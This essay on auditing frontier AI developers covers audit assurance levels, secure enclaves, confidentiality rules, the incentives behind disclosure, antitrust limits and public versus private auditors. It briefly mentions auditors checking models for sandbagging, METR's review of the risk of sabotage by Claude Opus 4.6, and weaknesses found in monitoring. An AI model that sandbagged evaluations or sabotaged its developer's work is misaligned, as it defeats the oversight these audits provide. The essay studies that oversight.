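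In an AAL-2 audit, the auditors have several months, some access to the model's internals and samples of the company's testing logs. They rerun some of the company's hacking tests. For example, the logs might show that the company's testers gave the model only ten minutes per task, and the auditors might find that it solves six of 200 tasks when given two hours. The company's claim would then be false, and the auditors could explain why the company got it wrong.

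If the auditors can reproduce the company's results, they look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internals. They also compare statistical "signatures" to confirm that the model on sale is the one they tested, and check internal records to see whether the company followed its own rules before release. They could then report that they had reproduced the company's tests and that the company had followed its release procedure.

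Even this wouldn't prove that the model cannot assist an attack, and it would reveal nothing about a more capable model that the company had withheld from the auditors. A developer that wants an auditor to confirm its claim should probably claim something narrower, for example that the model solves fewer than 1% of a specified set of tasks with specified tools and a set time limit.

### Giving auditors access without losing secrets

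A company has reason to worry that an auditor could copy a model or take a useful idea to the next company she audits. Brundage and colleagues borrow two solutions from financial and legal advisers, who face a similar problem when one company considers buying a competitor.

A secure room, or "clean room", is a physical room or isolated computer system where an auditor can study sensitive files but can't take them away. A restricted team, or "clean team", is a group of people who may see the files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In an AI audit, two specialists might read the details of a new training method and tell their colleagues only whether it weakens a safeguard. The company can also divide the work so that no outsider sees everything.

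One risk of working on site is that evaluators may overhear or see things unrelated to the audit. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating them away from other projects, supervising them, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

A secure computing enclave can protect both sides' secrets. It is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. A test would go roughly as follows:

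1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test and report only certain results.
2. The hardware sends each of them a signed statement confirming that the enclave is running exactly that program.
3. The company sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in her encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases the agreed results, such as the share of tasks that the model solved.

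An enclave lets an auditor test a model without getting a copy of it or showing the company the questions, so the company can't train its next model to answer them. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but according to Brundage and colleagues, only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Enclaves also can't help an auditor find out whether engineers feel free to report problems.

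### When conclusions expire, and who reads them

Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version and its safety settings. Suppose an auditor confirms that a model without internet access poses little risk of cyberattacks. If the company lets the model browse the web a few weeks later, it should tell the auditor beforehand, and the conclusion should be flagged or downgraded until she has reviewed the change.

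Different parts of an audit would run on different schedules. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and software would monitor day-to-day changes in settings. Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change must be to invalidate an audit's conclusion. Auditors would never finish if every small update counted, but a company could change its system gradually without triggering a review if only large ones did.

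Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 listed conditions under which its conclusions would apply to other models. METR thought the list should also have included the condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. Outside reviewers are useful for spotting such gaps because the company's own staff may take the missing condition for granted.

The company's board would always get the full report, but regulators would get it only "in some cases", which leaves room for argument about the most important cases. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the auditors' work. If the company and the auditor disagreed about what to remove from a public version, an arbitrator could decide.

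### Speed, goodwill and false comfort

AI companies release models faster than reviewers can assess them. People had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks by the time METR finished its review. METR counted the absence of major incidents as evidence, and wrote that it would have been less confident without it. Expiry dates and continuous monitoring would help keep conclusions current, but to have a review finished before release, the company has to give auditors earlier access or wait for them.

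Reviewers also depend on the goodwill of the companies they review. METR is funded by donations, which protects it from pressure by paying clients, but companies have given it model access and usage credits. A company could withdraw these after a harsh review. That possibility might lead even an honest evaluator to soften her wording or leave out a doubtful finding.

Legal rights of access, like those in Illinois, are the obvious remedy, though independent funding would help too. Evaluators could also count it against a company when it refuses access, but Buck points out that when the rating project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security, partly because it had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible. An evaluator who makes her best guess instead rewards companies that hide bad results. Buck adds that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships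 with developers and could survive losing them. That independence is probably the best protection an evaluator can have without a legal right of access, but few groups with deep access have it.

Even a good review can falsely reassure people. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 itself was very low, but it hadn't examined whether criminals could misuse the model or steal it. A customer who hears only that METR agreed the risk was very low might think it had approved the model in general. Clearly stating the scope and assurance level would help readers who look for them, but a company could still advertise only that its model was "independently reviewed". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 engagements wouldn't count as audits under some other industries' standards.

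They still think AAL-1 is better than letting companies assess themselves, and METR's reviews support that view. METR's objections led Anthropic to revise its report, and three weeks of testing uncovered weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that its own staff had missed. These are good reasons to commission such reviews, but a favourable one is not proof of safety.

### Levels reached by late 2026

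Brundage and colleagues class METR's review of the 2025 pilot report as one of the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and evaluators standardised their methods. AAL-2 requires months of work and broader evidence about the company's practices, and none of METR's 2026 reviews reached it. The Opus 4.6 review took about three weeks and relied mostly on documents and Anthropic's answers. One evaluator spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring, and the investigation at OpenAI took six days on site.

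The on-site reviews don't correspond exactly to any one level. The evaluator at Anthropic worked on live internal systems, which goes beyond what AAL-1 calls for, but examined only a small part of the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 would be very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but hoped heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

The ongoing arrangement that Anthropic's chief executive has promised could reach AAL-2, but the evaluators would have to examine the company's release decisions and security as well as its internal AI agents, and stay long enough to check whether it fixes the problems they find.

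## The cases compared: who learns what, and what follows

None of the eleven arrangements in the table gives the public a full, unedited report. They differ in who else can read it and who decides that.

| Arrangement | Who chooses / pays the auditor | Who reads the full report | Who controls release | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines (IOSA) | IATA / airline | Airline, IATA, approved applicants | Airline | Registry status | No registration until fixed, with some extensions |
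| Governments, safety (ICAO) | ICAO / usually ICAO | All member states | ICAO | Score, and serious concerns that stay open | State decides on the fix; exposure if it delays |
| Governments, security (ICAO) | ICAO / usually ICAO | Audited state | ICAO | Worldwide averages | Other states learn that a serious concern exists |
| US nuclear plants (INPO) | INPO / members' dues | Company and its insurer | INPO's rules | Nothing | More visits and help; suspension possible |
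| Tankers (SIRE) | Oil company / usually shipowner | Approved buyers and governments | OCIMF's rules | Nothing | Charterers may reject the ship |
| Audit firms (PCAOB) | PCAOB / PCAOB | Audit firm and regulators | PCAOB | Failed audits without clients' names, and unfixed weaknesses | 12 months to fix before publication |
| Hiring software (New York City) | Employer / employer | Employer | Employer | Summary, if posted | Nothing required |
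| Large platforms (EU) | Platform / platform | Platform and regulators | Platform, within legal limits | Redacted report | Formal reply within a month |
| High-risk AI with a notified body (EU) | Usually provider / provider | Provider, and authorities that ask | EU law | Certificate details for most systems | No certificate |
| Frontier AI (Illinois, from 2028) | Developer / developer | Developer | Developer, within legal limits | Summary and redacted report | State may sue |
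| METR's review of Anthropic | Developer / METR's donors | Developer and METR | Developer, through a veto | METR's review | Nothing binding |

In the five arrangements that cover algorithms and AI, the audited company normally chooses the auditor. In the other six it doesn't, and IATA took that choice away from airlines after years of letting them pick from a list of firms. AI audits have so far adopted the confidentiality of the older programmes without the safeguard of preventing companies from choosing their own auditors.

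### Four rules for releasing a report

Under a consent rule, the audited organisation decides who reads its report. This works between airlines, which can drop a partner that refuses to share its report, but not for passengers.

A programme can instead let every approved member read every report, as OCIMF does with tanker inspections and ICAO does with safety audits. An operator then can't hide a bad report from the readers who matter most to it. But the members have to interpret the reports and act on them, and outsiders still learn nothing.

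Sending the full report to a regulator suits dangers that customers have little reason to care about. A hospital will worry about missed tumours, but a company that buys a chatbot may not mind that criminals could use the same model to plan an attack. But the regulator still has to act on the report, and the European Commission was slow to act on X's.

The remaining rule is to publish only if a problem persists. The PCAOB does this with audit firms' quality controls, and ICAO does it with serious safety concerns. Of the four rules, only this one makes confidentiality depend on fixing the problem. However, outsiders can't check the fixes that the oversight body accepted.

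A single finding can fall under several of these rules in turn. ICAO, for example, shares its serious safety concerns first with the audited state, then with other governments, and then with the public. INPO has no such sequence, so its president had to ask the failing owner of Peach Bottom to pass on his criticism.

### Does secrecy buy candour?

The candour argument is easier to assess with hypothetical numbers. Suppose 100 operators have 10 defects each. Publishing audit results makes operators less willing to join a voluntary scheme and less open with auditors, but more likely to fix the defects auditors find.

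| Scheme | Operators audited | Defects found at each | Share fixed | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, restricted | 90 | 8 | 70% | 504 |
| Voluntary, public | 60 | 5 | 95% | 285 |
| Compulsory, restricted | 100 | 7 | 70% | 490 |
| Compulsory, public | 100 | 7 | 95% | 665 |

In the voluntary scheme, either drawback alone would make publication the worse choice. If publication reduced only the number of operators that joined, they would fix 60 × 8 × 0.95 = 456 defects. If it reduced only candour, they would fix about 428, compared with 504 under restricted sharing.

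Publication leads to more repairs in the compulsory scheme because auditors find seven defects at each operator whether or not anyone volunteers information. Compulsion alone wouldn't guarantee this result. If auditors still found eight defects under secrecy and only five under publication, secrecy would lead to more repairs, 560 compared with 475. At these repair rates, publication leads to more repairs as long as auditors find at least 74% as many defects as they would in confidence (70 ÷ 95).

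A restricted scheme can also raise its repair rate without publishing anything. IOSA does this by keeping an airline off the registry until the airline has closed its audit findings. If that rule raised repairs from 70% to 95% in the voluntary restricted scheme, operators would fix 684 defects, more than in any other version compared here. People arguing about secrecy can therefore overlook the more important question of whether anyone makes operators fix the defects.

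Nobody seems to have measured the loss of candour directly. The American courts came close in the dispute over INPO's reports, but never took the workers' testimony. There is better evidence that publication discourages participation, since some New York employers paid for bias audits and then declined to post them. The operators that stay out probably also have more defects than those that take part. Brundage and colleagues warn that selective participation in AI audits would leave responsible developers bearing the cost and the public exposed to the weakest developers.

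### When silence is bad news

According to one argument in economics, voluntary disclosure should reveal nearly everything. Suppose five airlines have audit scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can show its report to a possible partner or keep it private. If none of them showed a report, the partner would assume each had the average score, 3, so the airlines with 4 and 5 would gain by showing theirs. The partner would then expect the remaining airlines to score 2 on average, so the airline with 3 would show its report too. The airline with 2 would do the same for the same reason, and only the airline with 1 would have nothing to gain by showing its report.

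This process, called unravelling, requires reports that readers can trust and that cost little to show. Readers must also draw the right conclusion when a report is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested that last condition with 324 people in a laboratory. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

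About 95% of senders whose number was 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Silence benefited them because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Neither playing 45 rounds nor taking turns as the sender corrected this. Receivers became sceptical enough only when they learned the true number after every round. Late in the session, some players got statistics on how often senders disclosed each number, but these weren't enough.

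An airline's safety department is a bit like the receivers who got feedback, because it deals with partners repeatedly and sees how they perform. A company may choose an AI supplier only once every few years and may never find out what an unpublished review contained, so it is likely to be too trusting.

Silence can also have innocent causes. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) attribute incomplete disclosure to outside factors, such as the cost of disclosing, and to sellers' strategic reasons. For example, a seller may avoid testing its product so that it has nothing to disclose, or withhold a good result because buyers would then expect good results every year. Fear of lawsuits can also make buyers less suspicious of silence. In the model in *No news is good news*, hiding bad news is risky for a manager, so silence is weaker evidence of concealment.

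The best performers also sometimes withhold their results. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Disclosure generally fell as results got worse, but among restaurants with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves.

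Readers can learn more from the absence of a published audit if they know who was required to publish one. They know this for the EU's large platforms but not for New York's employers.

### What happened when inspectors published their results

The strongest evidence for publication comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about serious violations, generally when the penalty passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000. Workplaces fined just above the cutoff are probably much like those fined just below it, so any later difference in what happens nearby is likely due to the press release.

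Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* and found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), similar workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. But compliance did not improve where unions were weak. Employers probably feared what organised workers would do with the news, so publishing an AI audit may achieve little unless some reader can make trouble for the developer.

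Restaurant grades are a more cautionary case. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998. *The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Leslie and Jin, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital cases of foodborne illness fell by about 20%. That fall became a standard argument for publishing inspection results.

The finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness was probably a mistake. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so cases were bound to fall afterwards. The original method found the same effect in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. With a corrected model and a better comparison group, the effect disappeared. The paper didn't re-examine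 the findings on inspection scores and customers, which may still be right.

Grades can also distort inspections. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) found that New York City's restaurant grading system shifted inspectors' time from serious hazards to disputes over grades, and that a good score didn't meaningfully predict later cleanliness. Meltzer, however, using records for every graded restaurant in the city, found that compliance improved after a period of adjustment. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that public report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because hospitals became more selective about their patients.

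The press releases publicised only serious violations, whereas restaurant grades give every business something to dispute. That is some reason to follow the PCAOB's approach for AI and publish serious problems that a developer hasn't fixed, rather than a score for every developer. It isn't conclusive, because workplaces and restaurants differ in many other ways.

### Sharing findings with competitors

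Airlines are the only direct commercial rivals in the table that can read one another's full reports. Oil companies read reports on their suppliers, and INPO doesn't show members the details of each other's reviews. AI developers that wanted to read one another's audits would have to consider competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell each other because sharing information could help them limit competition.

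*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, proposes judging an exchange of information by whether the information is strategic or routine, current or historical, and specific to one company or pooled. A finding that a developer's safeguards fail on long tasks, which will delay its next model by three months, is strategic, current and specific, so it carries the most legal risk. A count of all the access-control weaknesses that auditors found across the industry two years ago would be much safer to share, but it wouldn't help anyone fix a current problem.

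American law on collaboration between competitors became less clear in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on it. The agencies have since asked for comments on new ones. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation between AI developers. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only publicly released models, and an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased ones.

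Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training on its outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it. The testimony is specific enough to take seriously, although legal caution can be a convenient excuse for companies that would rather not cooperate, and the article's authors helped develop a bill to solve the problem.

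That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that exchange information in good faith about listed security risks, including theft of models, help with weapons and loss of human control. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and had essentially no other purpose. Any company receiving the information would need internal controls on how it uses that information, and the protection wouldn't cover exchanges of price or cost information.

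The bill would probably protect sharing an audit finding that a model's weights are easy to steal, but not a finding that a model gives dangerous medical advice, because that isn't on the list. It also covers "assistance", which includes lending staff, so developers might be able to review each other's security with borrowed engineers, as nuclear operators do.

The more controversial part of the bill would let companies agree to delay or limit AI development if they first notified the Justice Department. In September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown. The same month, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described an attempt to attach an exemption to military legislation.

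The government has been sceptical of the companies' motives. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, the FTC's chairman questioned their sincerity in asking for safety rules and exemptions at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a similar reaction from the administration. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection at all.

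Sharing audit findings is much easier to defend than agreeing on a slowdown, and Congress could treat the two separately. Guidance from the agencies would be quicker than legislation but wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Similarly, in cybersecurity, the agencies issued a reassuring statement in 2014, but Congress still passed an antitrust exemption in 2015.

### Audit reports in court

An audit report can help either side in a lawsuit. Suppose an auditor tells the X-ray software company in March that it closes complaints without analysing them, and in October the software misses a patient's tumour. The report is evidence that the company took reasonable care if it fixed its complaints process in April, but proves that it knew about the problem if it did nothing. Brundage and colleagues emphasise the favourable use, expecting audits to help developers, and companies that adopt AI, show that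 they acted responsibly while legal standards are unsettled.

Restricted sharing gives limited protection here, because a court can still order a company to produce the report. Each new reader also takes on some risk. A hospital that read about the complaints and kept relying on the software would have to justify that decision, as Total did after it vetted the Erika and hired it anyway.

Companies may respond by asking auditors not to look too closely, which is worse than secrecy because then nobody knows about the problem. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditing, provided that auditors follow established good practice. They add that the protection shouldn't leave a gap in liability. A sensible version would protect the auditor from retaliation by a client while still letting the patient use the finding.

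### Which audits need a public body

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares nine audit regimes, mostly American, to work out which AI audits governments should do themselves. The regimes include aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were hard to verify, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, where there are far more things to audit and each failure does less harm.

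They derive three steps from this. A government first asks how critical the audit is, then who has or could efficiently build the skills and capacity to do it, and then which type of auditor fits both answers. For AI, they recommend that public bodies, or experts appointed by those bodies, carry out tests that need access to a model's internals and concern critical risks such as weapons. Private auditors under public oversight could examine company governance and most security practices, and run standard benchmark tests.

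Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing AI systems in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU might need hundreds of audit staff, and that investigating a single threat could take up to a dozen people. They describe the estimate as a rough first approximation, scaled to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison shows how governments divide the work but not whether the division succeeds. Aviation is one of their main examples of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees. Their reasoning about sensitive information is more persuasive. If a test might reveal how to make a weapon, officials with security clearances are better suited to read the results than an audit firm that will later work for a competitor.

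### Where AI differs from aircraft, reactors and ships

There are only about five leading developers of frontier AI. IATA can publish statistics from hundreds of airlines without exposing any of them, but readers could often guess which AI company "Developer A" was. Peer review is harder too, because every reviewer would come from a direct competitor.

AI also changes too fast for the one-year deadlines that airlines and audit firms get, because a developer could replace a model several times in a year. The deadline for a dangerous fault would have to be within weeks or before the next release, whichever came first. Slower problems, such as managers who ignore the safety team, could have longer deadlines.

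Frontier AI also lacks agreed audit criteria as detailed as IOSA's, so two competent auditors might disagree about whether a result is a failure. Until such criteria exist, readers will need the auditor's reasoning as well as the verdict, and a public count of findings would mostly reward companies with lenient auditors.

Finally, some AI findings are dangerous to disclose. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards help an attacker immediately and may work on other companies' models, whereas a report that an airline's mechanics skip a check doesn't help anyone crash a plane. ICAO's security audits are a closer precedent for these findings than IOSA, though problems found in the ICAO audits were fixed slowly, which suggests a danger in withholding too much. An overseer could keep the method of attack secret and still announce, after a fixed period, that a named developer had left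 a serious weakness unfixed.
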